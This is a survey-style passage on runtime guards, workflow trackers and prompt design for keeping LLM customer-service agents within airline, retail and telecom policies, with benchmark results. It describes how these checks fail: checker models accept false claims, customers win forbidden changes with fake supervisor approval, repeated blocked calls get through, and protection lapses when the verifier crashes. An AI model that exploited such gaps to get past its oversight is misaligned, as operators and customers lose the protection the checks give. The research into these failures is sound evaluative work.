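A guard enforces the rules in its code or checklist, which may not match the policy. *PolicyGuard* compared its generated airline checklist with the policy and found that it fully covered 34 of the 43 requirements, partly covered eight and omitted one, the ban on changing cabin after a flight in the booking has been flown. The checklist also gave gold members in business class three free bags instead of four. A code guard with that error would reject every correct booking with four free bags, so a mistake in translating the policy affects every customer the rule covers.

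ToolGuard's translation was less complete. In Zwerdling and colleagues' tests, the best-scoring model found 77% of the policy passages relevant to each tool. The researchers consider missed passages worse than irrelevant ones, because an expert reviewing the list can delete a wrong entry more easily than notice a missing one. Performance also dropped when they added irrelevant rules to the document, like those a real company manual might contain.

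Some disputes over how to translate a policy into code have no obvious answer. The guard above checks that the booking belongs to the customer. *PolicyGuard*'s checklist marks a rule of this kind as unsupported by the airline's policy text, whereas *LEANGUARD* counts 268 calls as authorization failures because they acted on something the customer did not own. A sensible airline would want the check, but someone has to decide that and write it down.

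Even a correct rule gives the wrong verdict if the facts are wrong. Palumbo and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if the facts given to FORGE accurately describe what happened. A language model used as a checker can accept false claims in the text it reads. In one *PolicyGuard* run, an agent claimed that a flight existed on the requested date. The checker accepted the claim and approved the call, which then failed because the booking system had no such flight.

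Customers can exploit this weakness. When simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved their request, *PolicyGuard*'s pass^4 on refusal tasks fell from 100% to 87.5%, although the unguarded agent scored only 75%. Such claims don't affect a code guard that reads the fare from the database, which is a good reason to use code for every condition that it can check against the data.

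Guards also leave many actions unchecked. *PolicyGuard* covers six airline tools and does not check lookups or promises, so an agent can promise a refund that the policy forbids. An agent can also disclose private information without changing the database, for example by reading out another customer's itinerary. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* similarly criticizes Progent for not addressing attacks that work through the agent's text.

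A guard that checks each call separately can also approve every step of a workflow that breaks the policy as a whole, a problem *Compositional Policy Violations* describes. For example, several refunds might each fall under a limit but exceed it together. Code can catch this by keeping a running total, but only if the developer anticipated the problem.

Finally, blocking cannot make an agent finish its work, as Schneider's distinction implies. After a telecom customer pays an overdue bill, the policy requires the agent to verify that the bill's status has changed to paid. If the agent ends the conversation without checking, there is no call for a guard to block. With GPT 5.4-mini, a smaller model, ToolGuard raised pass^4 on refusal tasks from 37.5% to 66.7%, but the number of permitted tasks the agent completed on all four attempts fell from one to zero. A guard can return advice along with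 a block, as *PolicyGuard* does, but only after the agent has proposed an action, and the model still has to follow the advice.

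## The case for hybrids that track the procedure in code

Some procedures consist mostly of steps that come before any action a guard would check. In τ²-bench's telecom domain, for example, the agent follows a manual for phone repairs. If picture messages fail, the agent must check that the phone has service, then that mobile data works, before looking for causes specific to picture messages, such as a missing app permission. An agent that skips the data check breaks the procedure without making any call that a guard could block. Kang and colleagues find that 20 of the manual's 21 requirements depend on the order of steps.

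A system prompt can include the whole manual, but at every turn the model has to work out from a growing conversation which steps are done. Salesforce says that agents on an earlier version of Agentforce, the platform it sells for building business agents, sometimes returned to steps the user had already finished. A program that runs every step would keep track of its position, but it would need a path for every digression. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who interrupts a hospital booking to ask about a medical condition. To allow this, a developer has to add many connections to the program's graph.

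Hybrid designs let the model converse freely while code tracks what has happened. They differ in what the code tracks. FlowAgent checks which tool calls have already run, and Salesforce's Agent Script stores facts in variables. Kang and colleagues' tracker, PolicyGuide, saves a position in a graph, but a second model determines that position.

### FlowAgent: controllers before and after each decision

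In FlowAgent, the developer writes the procedure in a mixture of plain language and pseudocode, which goes into the model's prompt. The developer also lists each tool's preconditions, meaning the steps that must come before it. The flight change might look like this:

```text
APIs:
- name: get_reservation_details
  precondition: [get_user_details]
- name: update_reservation_flights
  precondition: [get_reservation_details]
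ANSWERs:
- name: report_change_made
  precondition: [update_reservation_flights]
Procedure:
  Look up the customer, then the booking.
  If the fare is basic economy, refuse to change the flights.
  Otherwise list the new flights, ask for a yes and make the change.
```

When a customer message arrives, the program runs this cycle:

1. Pre-decision controllers compare the conversation with the preconditions and tell the model which steps it can't take yet.
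2. The model generates a reply or a tool call.
3. Post-decision controllers check the output. If one of them rejects it, the output has no effect and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
4. The program runs an accepted tool call and starts the cycle again, or sends an accepted reply to the customer.

Shi and colleagues call the advice in step 1 soft control and the checks in step 3 hard constraints. Other controllers limit repeated calls and the length of the conversation.

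Preconditions can also apply to what the agent tells the user. In one example, a patient says "Just tell me the result of the appointment" before the agent has booked anything. If the model announces a successful booking, the controller rejects that answer because the booking call has not run. However, in the complete hospital procedure in the paper's appendix, only the tools have preconditions.

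This kind of precondition requires an earlier step but does not check its result. If the model makes the change call right after fetching the booking, the sketch above allows it, even on a basic economy fare. The developer could also require the agent to have asked for confirmation, but this would not establish that the customer said yes.

The advice may matter as much as the blocking. When Shi and colleagues removed the post-decision controllers, success on their three datasets fell by 1.6, 1.4 and 8.3 percentage points. Removing the pre-decision controllers as well lowered it by another 12.0, 8.3 and 0.6 points. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because the complete system's success rates in this experiment are nearly double those in the paper's main test of the same kind, so the two set-ups must have differed.

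### Agent Script: logic and prompt text in one file

Agent Script is the language of the current version of Agentforce, which became generally available in February 2026. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Language Characteristics*, an arrow introduces instructions that run as code, and a vertical bar introduces text for the model. A simplified script for the flight change could be:

```text
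subagent change_flight:
  reasoning:
    instructions: ->
      if @variables.booking_id is None:
        transition to @subagent.find_booking
      run @actions.get_booking
        with booking_id=@variables.booking_id
        set @variables.changeable=@outputs.changeable
      if @variables.changeable == False:
        | Explain that this fare does not allow flight changes.
      else:
        | List the new flights and price. Ask for an explicit yes.
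    actions:
      change_flights: @actions.change_flights
        available when @variables.changeable == True and @variables.confirmed == True
```

A subagent is the part of an agent that handles one kind of request. The platform processes the subagent's instructions from top to bottom to assemble a prompt, and the model starts only when the prompt is complete. For a basic economy booking, the prompt includes the line about explaining the refusal but omits the one about listing flights. In an example from Salesforce's *Agent Script Flow of Control*, code checks whether a parcel is late and adds an instruction to apologise only if it is.

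The script controls the model with `available when`, which removes a tool from the model's list until a condition holds, and `transition`, which moves the conversation to another subagent. Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* on required workflows warns that hiding tools does not make an agent follow a procedure. If the sensitive tools are hidden until the customer has verified their identity, the agent can use the other tools and never ask for verification. A transition at the top of the instructions sends the customer to the identity check before the model generates anything. Developers also have to remember to hide tools, because, as Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern* on filters notes, the model can call any available tool, even if no instruction mentions it.

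In Salesforce's main example, a bank transfer, code checks the accounts, the amount, the transfer limit and the balance. The variable `validation_passed` starts as false and becomes true only if every check succeeds. Until then, the transfer tool isn't in the model's list of tools. When the tool runs, it takes the accounts and the amount from stored variables, so the model can't substitute other values after the checks.

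Salesforce advises developers never to let the model set such a variable, because that would bring back the variability the gate is meant to remove. For the flight change, code can set `changeable` from the booking record. But if the customer agrees in her own words, a model has to decide whether `confirmed` is true, as in the action guard.

Hiding a tool is also less precise than checking a proposed call, because the code must decide whether to hide the tool before the model has chosen any arguments. τ-bench uses one tool to change both flights and cabins, so hiding it to prevent a flight change would also prevent permitted cabin changes. The sketch therefore assumes a separate tool for changing flights.

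Where developers place code also affects whether it runs. A block called `before_reasoning` runs when the conversation enters a subagent, after every tool call and at each new customer message. A block called `after_reasoning` runs once the model has finished, but Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* says the platform skips it if the subagent hands over to another one partway through. The platform also skips it when the model chooses to display a tool's output directly to the user. A mandatory check in `after_reasoning` may therefore not run, so Salesforce recommends moving such logic to the start of the next subagent.

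Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* says that a script gets business rules "right every time". Kharrat and van Leuken, two product managers at the company, rank Agent Script as the highest of six levels of control and say it handles complex dependencies "with absolute precision". These are the company's claims about its own product. Its documentation supports the narrower claim that the coded branches work as written if they run and their variables are correct. A model usually still decides which subagent handles a message, so if it classifies a flight-change request as a general question, the request may never reach the script above.

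### PolicyGuide: a second model follows a graph

Kang and colleagues had GPT 5.4 turn each τ²-bench policy into a graph before any conversations began. The model listed the tools and types of request, planned the procedures, wrote each part of the graph and reviewed the result. Programs then checked, among other things, that a conversation could reach every step and that every tool that changes data had an authorization step. The airline graph has 158 nodes, the retail graph 104 and the telecom graph 127. The researchers compared the graphs with the policies by hand but did not edit the graphs.

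Each node has a condition for moving on. The instructions for writing the graphs require eligibility conditions to test the outcome of a check, not whether the agent performed it. For example, a request to change a basic economy ticket would meet the condition "Has the agent checked the fare?" once the agent had looked it up. It would not meet "Does the fare allow changes?", so it would stay at that node, where the guidance is to refuse.

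The algorithm that runs before the agent answers each customer message is, in outline:

```text
match the requests in the conversation to the saved requests
for each open request:
    position = saved position, or the start of the graph if new
    while position is not an end point:
        if the conversation does not satisfy this step:
            stop here
        position = next step on the branch that fits
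    if position is an end point:
        mark the request done
    else:
        write guidance for the step at this position
combine the guidance and return it with the updated requests
```

A single call to the verifier model carries out all of this, even though it looks like a program. The verifier's instructions tell it to quote each step's condition, cite the evidence and decide whether the step is satisfied, then output the new positions in a fixed format. Before saving the positions, code rejects any node that isn't in the graph and any authorization for a tool that isn't on the list of mutating tools.

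In the last section's example, an agent told a customer, without fetching her booking, that her ticket allowed changes. With PolicyGuide, that conversation might go as follows.

1. The customer gives her user ID and reservation ID, and asks whether she can fly on Friday instead of Thursday. The request is new, so the verifier starts at the beginning of the graph. It stops at the profile lookup, because no tool result has confirmed who she is, and tells the agent to load the profile and fetch the booking.
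2. The agent makes both lookups and finds an economy fare. The verifier does not run after a lookup, so the agent interprets the fare itself and tells her that she can change flights.
3. She chooses a Friday morning flight. The verifier resumes from the saved position, finds the two lookups, accepts the fare and stops at the confirmation step. It tells the agent to state the flight and price and ask for a yes. If the agent calls `update_reservation_flights` instead, code removes the call and runs the verifier again.
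4. She says yes and asks to add a suitcase. The verifier authorizes the flight change and gives the agent the exact arguments. It also opens a second request at the start of the graph, passes the identification steps because the conversation already satisfies them, and stops where the agent must confirm the suitcase and its price. The agent receives both instructions in one message.
5. The agent changes the flight and asks about the suitcase. When the customer replies, the verifier finds the successful result and marks the flight change as done.

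The agent now receives the instruction to fetch the booking before it first replies, earlier than any guard on the change call could intervene. But if the booking is basic economy and the agent misreads it in step 2, the customer still gets a wrong answer. By the theorem on coverage, even a perfect verifier on this schedule would guarantee a valid procedure only if the agent could not go wrong between the verifier's runs.

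### A large gain in telecom and almost none in retail

Kang and colleagues used GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. The table gives pass^4 for each domain.

| Domain | Tasks | No guard or tracker | *PolicyGuard* | PolicyGuide | Gain over no guard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% | 16.0 points (2.0 to 30.0) |
| Retail | 114 | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% | 1.8 points (−7.0 to 10.5) |
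| Telecom | 114 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% | 42.1 points (31.6 to 52.6) |

The mean across domains rises from 42% to 62%, and telecom accounts for about 70% of that increase. Retail shows no significant gain, and Kang and colleagues found that only one of its 28 requirements depends on the sequence of steps. Before changing a retail order, the agent has to check its status, the items, the payment method and the customer's consent, but the sequence usually doesn't matter. A guard that reads the conversation can therefore check these requirements when the agent proposes the change.

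In the airline domain, PolicyGuide leads *PolicyGuard* by only 4 points, with an interval from −8 to 16. *PolicyGuard* passed all 24 refusal tasks on every attempt, while PolicyGuide passed 22. Of the 26 tasks with a permitted change, PolicyGuide passed nine on every attempt and *PolicyGuard* passed five. These figures give an airline that worries mostly about forbidden changes little reason to prefer PolicyGuide.

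The telecom gain depends on how weak the unguided agent was in this set-up, where it scored far below the same model's leaderboard result. If an agent already succeeds nearly every time, a tracker can hardly improve its outcomes, although it might still improve the order of the agent's steps.

### Taking the tracker apart

PolicyGuide adds both a graph and a second model, so Kang and colleagues tested two reduced versions. One puts the graph in the agent's system prompt and removes the verifier, the saved positions, the guidance and the interception of early calls. The other keeps the verifier and its guidance but gives the verifier only the policy text, so it has no graph to save a position in. The retail and telecom results cover 40 tasks each, and all figures are pass^4.

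| Domain and tasks | No guard or tracker | Graph in the agent's prompt | Verifier without the graph | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, all | 46.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% | 62.0% |
| Airline, refusals | 75.0% | 83.3% | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| Airline, permitted changes | 19.2% | 15.4% | 19.2% | 34.6% |
| Retail, all | 57.5% | 35.0% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Retail, refusals | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
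| Retail, permitted changes | 55.6% | 30.6% | 55.6% | 69.4% |
| Telecom, all | 25.0% | 32.5% | 35.0% | 67.5% |
| Telecom, refusals | 42.9% | 57.1% | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Telecom, permitted changes | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 68.4% |

With the graph only in its prompt, the agent solved no more permitted tasks than the unguided agent in any domain, and it did much worse in retail. Of the 19 permitted telecom tasks, PolicyGuide solved 13 on every attempt, while the unguided agent and both reduced versions (the graph only in the prompt, and the verifier without the graph) each solved one. The verifier without the graph also makes extra model calls before each reply, so these calls alone can't explain PolicyGuide's advantage. The telecom result is good evidence that combining the graph and verifier matters.

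The retail result is much weaker evidence. PolicyGuide's lead over the unguided agent is 15 points on these 40 tasks but less than 2 points on all 114, so the larger figure may mostly reflect which tasks were in the sample. The graph-in-prompt result is also limited to one text, a model-generated graph with over 100 nodes per domain that was meant for a verifier to follow. A shorter procedure written for the agent might work better.

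Kang and colleagues also ran FlowAgent on the 40 telecom tasks. They used a program to translate their graph into FlowAgent's notation and kept FlowAgent's published controllers for preconditions and duplicate calls. FlowAgent solved 14 tasks (35.0%), compared with 32.5% for PolicyGuard and 67.5% for PolicyGuide. With the graph in its prompt and no controllers, the agent solved 13. The controllers probably added little because they check the agent's tool calls, while much of a phone repair consists of the customer's actions. But Kang and colleagues ran the comparison themselves with a graph designed for their system, and FlowAgent might have done better with a procedure written for it by hand.

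### Whether successful runs followed the procedure

Pass^4 measures only outcomes, so the researchers also checked the order of steps in the telecom runs. Two of them separately wrote rules from the policy and manual, then compared their versions and agreed on a final set. The rules cover identification, diagnosis before repair, consent, the order of fixes and the final test. Each system ran each of the 40 tasks four times, for a total of 160 runs.

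| System | Right outcome | Right outcome and valid process | Valid share of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard or tracker | 79 | 28 (17.5%) | 35.4% |
| *PolicyGuard* | 88 | 21 (13.1%) | 23.9% |
| Graph in the agent's prompt | 78 | 63 (39.4%) | 80.8% |
| Verifier without the graph | 104 | 68 (42.5%) | 65.4% |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 (56.2%) | 63.4% |

PolicyGuide has by far the most runs that were valid in both respects. But putting the graph in the prompt raised the unguided agent's number from 28 to 63, without making the agent succeed more often. When that version succeeded, it usually followed the procedure. The percentages in the last column are hard to compare because PolicyGuide succeeded in many runs where the others failed, and those runs may have involved longer procedures. Still, text in the prompt can considerably improve process compliance, which the pass^4 results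 alone would not show.

PolicyGuide still broke the required order in 52 of its 142 successful runs, and the researchers have not explained why. They examined its 18 failures. In ten, the verifier told the agent to hand the customer to a person although the policy allowed a repair. In the other eight, the agent said a handover was necessary but did not make the handover call before the verifier ran again.

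With PolicyGuide, the share of changes in successful runs that lacked a required lookup (near-misses) fell from 25.4% to 15.6% in the airline domain and from 47.6% to 34.7% in retail. The tracker seems to have improved the agent's process in retail even though its pass^4 score there barely changed. Kang and colleagues also tested 20 airline tasks in which simulated customers made persuasive false claims to get changes that the policy forbids. The customers succeeded in 20% of runs against the unguided agent, 12.5% against PolicyGuard and 8.7% against PolicyGuide. This fits the verifier's rule, which accepts a customer's word as proof of consent but not of eligibility. The difference between the two protected agents is only about three runs out of 80, so the test does not show that the tracker is safer than the guard.

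### What still depends on a model

PolicyGuide's code reliably saves whatever position the verifier reports, but that position may be wrong. If the verifier accepts a fare that does not allow changes, the code saves a position past the fare check, and the algorithm does not return to steps it has passed. Dennis and colleagues found the same weakness in their orchestrator, where one wrong routing decision could affect the rest of the conversation. PolicyGuide's verifier receives the whole conversation and policy each time, so it is more likely to notice a contradiction than a node with only its own instructions.

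The guidance is also only advice, because the code intercepts just one unauthorized change per customer message. The researchers tested this limit by forcing the agent to repeat the blocked call ten times at each of 13 points in saved conversations, and all 130 calls went through. The program intercepted unauthorized changes again after each new customer message, and it blocked every repeated attempt to transfer the customer to a person without authorization.

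When the verifier fails, the agent continues without it. In all 13 tests where the corrective check crashed after an interception, the agent's next attempt at the change went through. This keeps the conversation going, but an outage removes the protection, possibly without anyone noticing. An airline could instead block all changes until the verifier is working again, but it would then turn away customers with valid requests.

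Kang and colleagues call PolicyGuide a probabilistic aid and say it should not be the only control on high-stakes actions. For stricter use, they suggest intercepting every repeated attempt, blocking changes when the verifier fails, and using deterministic checks for rules that code can express. For the flight change, that would mean keeping the fare check in a guard on `update_reservation_flights` and using the tracker for the steps before the call.

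## How well current models follow long instructions

An airline could do without most guards and trackers if its agent reliably followed the policy in the system prompt. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers on system prompts and similar instructions and found contradictory claims about how close models are to this. Some papers report that stating values explicitly in the prompt makes unsafe outputs rarer, while others report that models remain unsafe for some uses despite explicit safety instructions. Neumann and colleagues warn that policymakers who treat the text of a prompt as a control on behaviour may get a "false sense of control".

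Studies also count different things. Some report the share of rules that a response follows, and others the share of responses that follow every rule. If an agent keeps each of twenty independent rules 99% of the time, it keeps all twenty about 82% of the time:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

If an agent follows each of twenty rules 99% of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all twenty about 82% of the time. Either figure could correctly be reported as the agent's reliability. To follow all twenty rules 99% of the time, it would have to follow each one about 99.95% of the time.

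### Ten to 160 rules at once

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following between 10 and 160 rules. Five rules appeared in every prompt: a word-count range, a required first word, a required closing sentence, a set number of paragraphs and a ban on exclamation marks. Each other rule required or banned a particular word. A program checked every rule. The table shows the share of essays that followed all of them. Each figure is based on 160 essays.

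| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

With 80 rules, the five models produced four perfect essays out of 800. With more rules they produced none.

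This decline is steeper than compounding alone would cause. If the rules are independent and equally hard, Claude Sonnet 5's score with ten rules means it kept each one about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, it would have written a perfect essay about 77% of the time with 40 rules and 60% with 80. It must therefore have kept each rule less often as the list grew, even though the added rules were easier than the five fixed ones.

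Eliav also wrote each list in four formats (markdown, plain text, continuous prose and a table) and placed it either in the system prompt or in the user's message. In every format, the collapse still occurred by the time the list reached 80 rules. The only large difference between formats was at 40 rules, where Gemini 3.5 Flash followed 18 percentage points fewer of the rules in prose than in plain text. Many of its failed responses contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like an internal check of the rules. Placement affected four of the five models, but not in a consistent direction. With 160 rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 followed 6.6 percentage points more of them when the list was in the user's message, while Gemini followed 8.7 points fewer.

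Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt once it has about 40 simultaneous rules, for example by splitting the rules across turns or adding a validation step. The study did not test whether splitting the rules helps, and it is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

Part of the decline may come from the task itself, because all the rules apply to one essay and every required word leaves less room for the others. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) makes this objection to most tests of this kind. For example, in an earlier study of coding rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 2% of the time when five other style rules applied. Such figures don't show how much of the drop is due to a limit of the model rather than a harder task.

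In Kutomanov's own test, the model copies out a meaningless text and replaces certain words according to a list of rules. Each rule governs only its own word, so satisfying one does not make another harder to satisfy. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. Doubling the number of rules lowered the odds of a correct replacement by about 35%, other things being equal. The number of rules therefore affects accuracy by itself, at least for this model. Kutomanov tested no other models, and current ones can probably handle more rules.

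### Instructions that no response can satisfy together

In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) added between one and twenty instructions, drawn at random from a pool of 22, to requests for advice and measured the average share of them that responses satisfied. With one instruction, all three models they tested followed it about 96% of the time. With twenty, the average response from Claude Sonnet 4.6 satisfied 60% of them, or about twelve, compared with 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

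Anand and Chattaraj did not screen the combinations for contradictions because, they reasoned, nobody screens real prompts either. By their count, 15 pairs in the pool are impossible to satisfy together, such as "at most 50 words" and "at least 150 words". Four of these pairs share no instructions with one another. A set of twenty leaves out only two of the 22 instructions, so it always contains at least two of those four pairs, and any response must break at least one instruction in each. Even a perfect model can therefore score at most 90%. The practical limit is probably lower, since a 50-word answer has little room for the headed sections that other instructions require.

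Models also failed combinations that they could have satisfied. Sonnet always followed the instructions to write exactly five bullet points and to include a section listing assumptions when given each alone, but it never followed both together. On about 12% of the satisfiable pairs, Sonnet failed significantly more often than its success with each instruction alone would predict. GPT-5-mini had the fewest conflicting pairs of the three models but the lowest score with twenty instructions, so conflicts between two instructions cannot explain its whole decline.

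The ranking also depended on the task. When the models wrote code instead of giving advice, GPT-5-mini and Sonnet both followed about 44% of twenty instructions, and Gemini followed 34%.

If two instructions can't both be followed, the fault is in the policy, and moving them into code won't fix it. A code check that enforced two incompatible word limits would block every reply. Code checks are better suited to pairs of instructions that the model could follow but doesn't, because the model can try again after failing a check.

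### Rewriting the prompt

Anand and Chattaraj also tested whether a better prompt could recover some of the loss. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list of instructions once, before any requests arrived, as a numbered checklist with a reminder to verify every item. The model grouped the instructions by type, merged overlapping ones, and noted which to prefer when two conflicted. For comparison, one version added extra text to the original instructions, and another only sorted them by type.

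| Model, with twenty instructions | Original | Rewritten | Extra text | Sorted by type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.7% | 56.0% | 48.6% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.3% | 50.3% | 48.2% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 20.4% | 32.2% | 21.2% | 21.4% |

Rewriting lists of 8 to 20 instructions raised GPT-5-mini's score by 11.0 points and Gemini's by 3.3. Sonnet's fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a strong model already groups the instructions and settles their priority as it processes the prompt, so a rewrite that does this explicitly adds nothing. They think a weaker model doesn't do this reliably, so the rewrite helps.

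This explanation fits the results for the weaker models. Sorting alone barely helped GPT-5-mini, so the merging, the notes on priority or the final reminder probably made the difference. The explanation fits Sonnet less well. If Sonnet worked out the grouping anyway, sorting should have made no difference, but Sonnet scored about 13 points lower on the sorted list than on the original. Something about the altered prompts seems to have made its responses worse, but the experiment does not show what.

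A further test gave twenty instructions to nine models from three companies. The weaker models again tended to gain more. Claude Haiku gained 9 points, while Claude Opus lost 2 and Gemini Pro lost 1. Each of these results comes from a single run. "Weaker" here means only that a model followed fewer of the original instructions, so it had more room to improve.

Anand and Chattaraj did not compare the rewrites with a prompt that a skilled person had written. Their results support rewriting a disorganised prompt for a cheap model, but even after the rewrite GPT-5-mini broke about two-thirds of the twenty instructions.

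### Position, repetition and long sessions

Developers often put an important rule at the top or bottom of the prompt, hoping the model will follow it more reliably. The better position depends on the model. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) had seven models write marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts under up to 20 constraints. The Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models followed constraints near the start of the list more often, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mixtral followed later ones more often. In Kutomanov's test, the first eight rules on the list were followed equally well, but the odds of a correct replacement were about 60% lower for rules in positions 65 to 128 than for the first rule.

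Position seems to matter much less in a coding agent's instruction file. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested Claude Code on programming tasks in a project whose `CLAUDE.md` contained one easy rule: begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the comment in 60% to 68% of functions in the main conditions, while no model ever wrote it without the file.

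McMillan varied four features of the instructions:

- The file was between 25 and 500 lines long. Compliance was 60% for the shortest file and 64% for the longest.
- The rule stood at one of five places in a 250-line file. Compliance was 68% at the top and 62% at the bottom.
- The project had one instruction file or several. Adding a second made almost no difference, and adding two more in subfolders lowered compliance to 62%.
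- A second file contradicted the rule by banning such comments inside functions. Compliance was 64% with and without the contradiction.

None of these differences was statistically significant. For file length and contradiction, the data are evidence of no effect. For position and the number of files, McMillan can only rule out effects larger than about six points. The study also used a single simple rule, and a contradiction could matter more when neither instruction is as specific as "write this exact comment".

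The task made a larger difference. Sonnet wrote the comment in 84% of functions when building a button component, but in only 45% when refactoring a sidebar. Compliance also declined within sessions. When the agent built an analytics page, 98% of the functions it wrote in component files at the start of the session had the comment, compared with 66% in the middle and 14% near the end.

McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data and had not planned to test it, so it needs independent replication. It also varied by task, with no steady decline in one of the three longer tasks. Still, it shows that even a single, easily understood rule can fail during a long session, so too many instructions cannot be the only cause of such failures.

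Repeating instructions may help models follow them. Kutomanov describes an earlier study in which models answered questions about images while the number of requirements for the form of their answers grew. The share of requirements they followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share by an average of 22 percentage points. In a 2026 study that Kutomanov also cites, repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%.

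An airline's program could use this by restating the confirmation rule just before each reply. A workflow tracker similarly sends the agent guidance about the next step. But reminders alone do not seem to explain PolicyGuide's telecom results, since the version that sent guidance without using a graph did much worse.

### When only a few rules apply

An essay has to satisfy its word limit, required words and closing sentence all at once, whereas only some of the rules in a policy for changing flights apply at each step. When the agent checks the fare, for example, the rules about baggage and refunds don't affect what it should do next. Suppose a policy contains 60 rules, six of which apply to a given request, and the agent follows each applicable rule 99% of the time. It would then handle about 94% of requests without breaking a rule (0.99^6). If all 60 rules applied to every request, the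 figure would be about 55% (0.99^60).

An 80-rule policy will therefore not necessarily fail just because no essay followed 80 rules perfectly. Dennis and colleagues' in-prompt agent, for instance, failed only 5% of conversations under a 55-node insurance procedure, by their judge's scoring. Kutomanov's results also support this. The test varied how many words in the text needed replacing, separately from the number of rules. Applying the rules barely reduced accuracy when only a few percent of the words needed replacing, but when every word did, GPT-4o mini's capacity fell to 18 or 19 rules, about half of the main figure.

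Conditional rules add a difficulty because the model has to recognise when they apply. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this with the system prompt of a text adventure game. They added between one and twenty rules that required specific text under particular conditions, then sent messages that triggered those conditions. The pass rates of all five models, including the reasoning models o3 mini and DeepSeek R1, approached zero as the number of rules grew. The task had no contradictory instructions, attacks, tools or long conversations to make it harder.

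Real system prompts in their collection contained 5.1 such rules on average, well below the top of the tested range. The tested models are also old. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash do far better on Eliav's twenty rules, but most of those rules concern single words and apply unconditionally, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the progress since 2025.

Tests based on real agent prompts suggest that models struggle with realistic instructions as well as artificial rules. Kutomanov describes AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark whose instructions contain about twelve constraints on average, some of them conditional. The best model tested fully followed fewer than 30% of these instructions. Models had the most trouble with complex conditions and tool descriptions, both of which are common in procedures. The exact figure is less certain because a judge model did part of the scoring.

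A long policy also takes up space in the model's input, but its length seems to cause less trouble than the number of simultaneous rules. In a second experiment, Eliav gave the same five models a fictional reference work and asked for specific facts from it. All five found at least 98% of them in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, 16 times the length of Dennis and colleagues' insurance procedure. Results varied for longer texts. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 found 38% of the facts in plain text and between 82% and 87% in the other formats.

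Eliav also asked questions that contained a false statement, as a customer might when describing a fare incorrectly. The models rarely agreed with the false statement, but they declined to answer more often when the input was very long. At 128,000 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 90% of these questions. An agent with a very long policy might therefore turn customers away more often than it accepts their mistakes, though Eliav did not test agents with tools.

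Following a procedure in order is harder than looking up a fact, because the agent also has to remember which steps it has completed, interpret tool results and stop at the right point. None of the studies of word and format rules measures these abilities or compares the same models on both kinds of task.

Results are mixed for the few models that appear in separate studies. Claude Opus 4.6 led the τ²-bench telecom leaderboard with a nearly perfect score, but in McMillan's test it wrote the required comment in only 55% of functions, compared with 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the same conditions. A score for following word or format rules is therefore a poor basis for predicting whether an agent will follow a company's procedure. It is more useful for predicting performance on similar tasks, such as writing a customer email that has to meet twenty requirements at once.

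### Whether stronger models need less outside control

If models keep improving, the guards and trackers that help today may soon have few errors left to correct. Kang and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They ran agents from three companies on the 50 airline tasks, using each agent's own model as the checker or verifier. The table shows the share of tasks solved on all four attempts.

| Model | No guard or tracker | *PolicyGuard* | PolicyGuide |
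|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 58% | 62% |

With PolicyGuide's tracker, Gemini solved ten more tasks and GPT 5.4 solved eight more, but Sonnet solved only three more. Sonnet without outside control also solved more tasks than either of the other models did with the tracker. For an airline choosing among these three, switching to the best model would have helped more than adding a tracker to a weaker one.

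In 24 of the tasks, the agent must refuse a forbidden change. Without added control, Sonnet passed 23 of these on every attempt, and GPT 5.4 and Gemini each passed 18. With *PolicyGuard*, all three passed all 24. Sonnet did worse on the 26 tasks with a permitted change, passing only 13 on its own and 15 with either form of control. Its remaining failures were therefore mostly unfinished work, which a guard cannot fix by blocking calls.

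This supports the claim that a stronger agent needs less help, but the evidence is limited. Three extra tasks out of 50 could easily be due to chance. The checker changed along with the agent, so the table doesn't separate the effect of a better agent from that of a better checker. All three agents also used a graph that GPT 5.4 wrote, which might not suit them all equally well.

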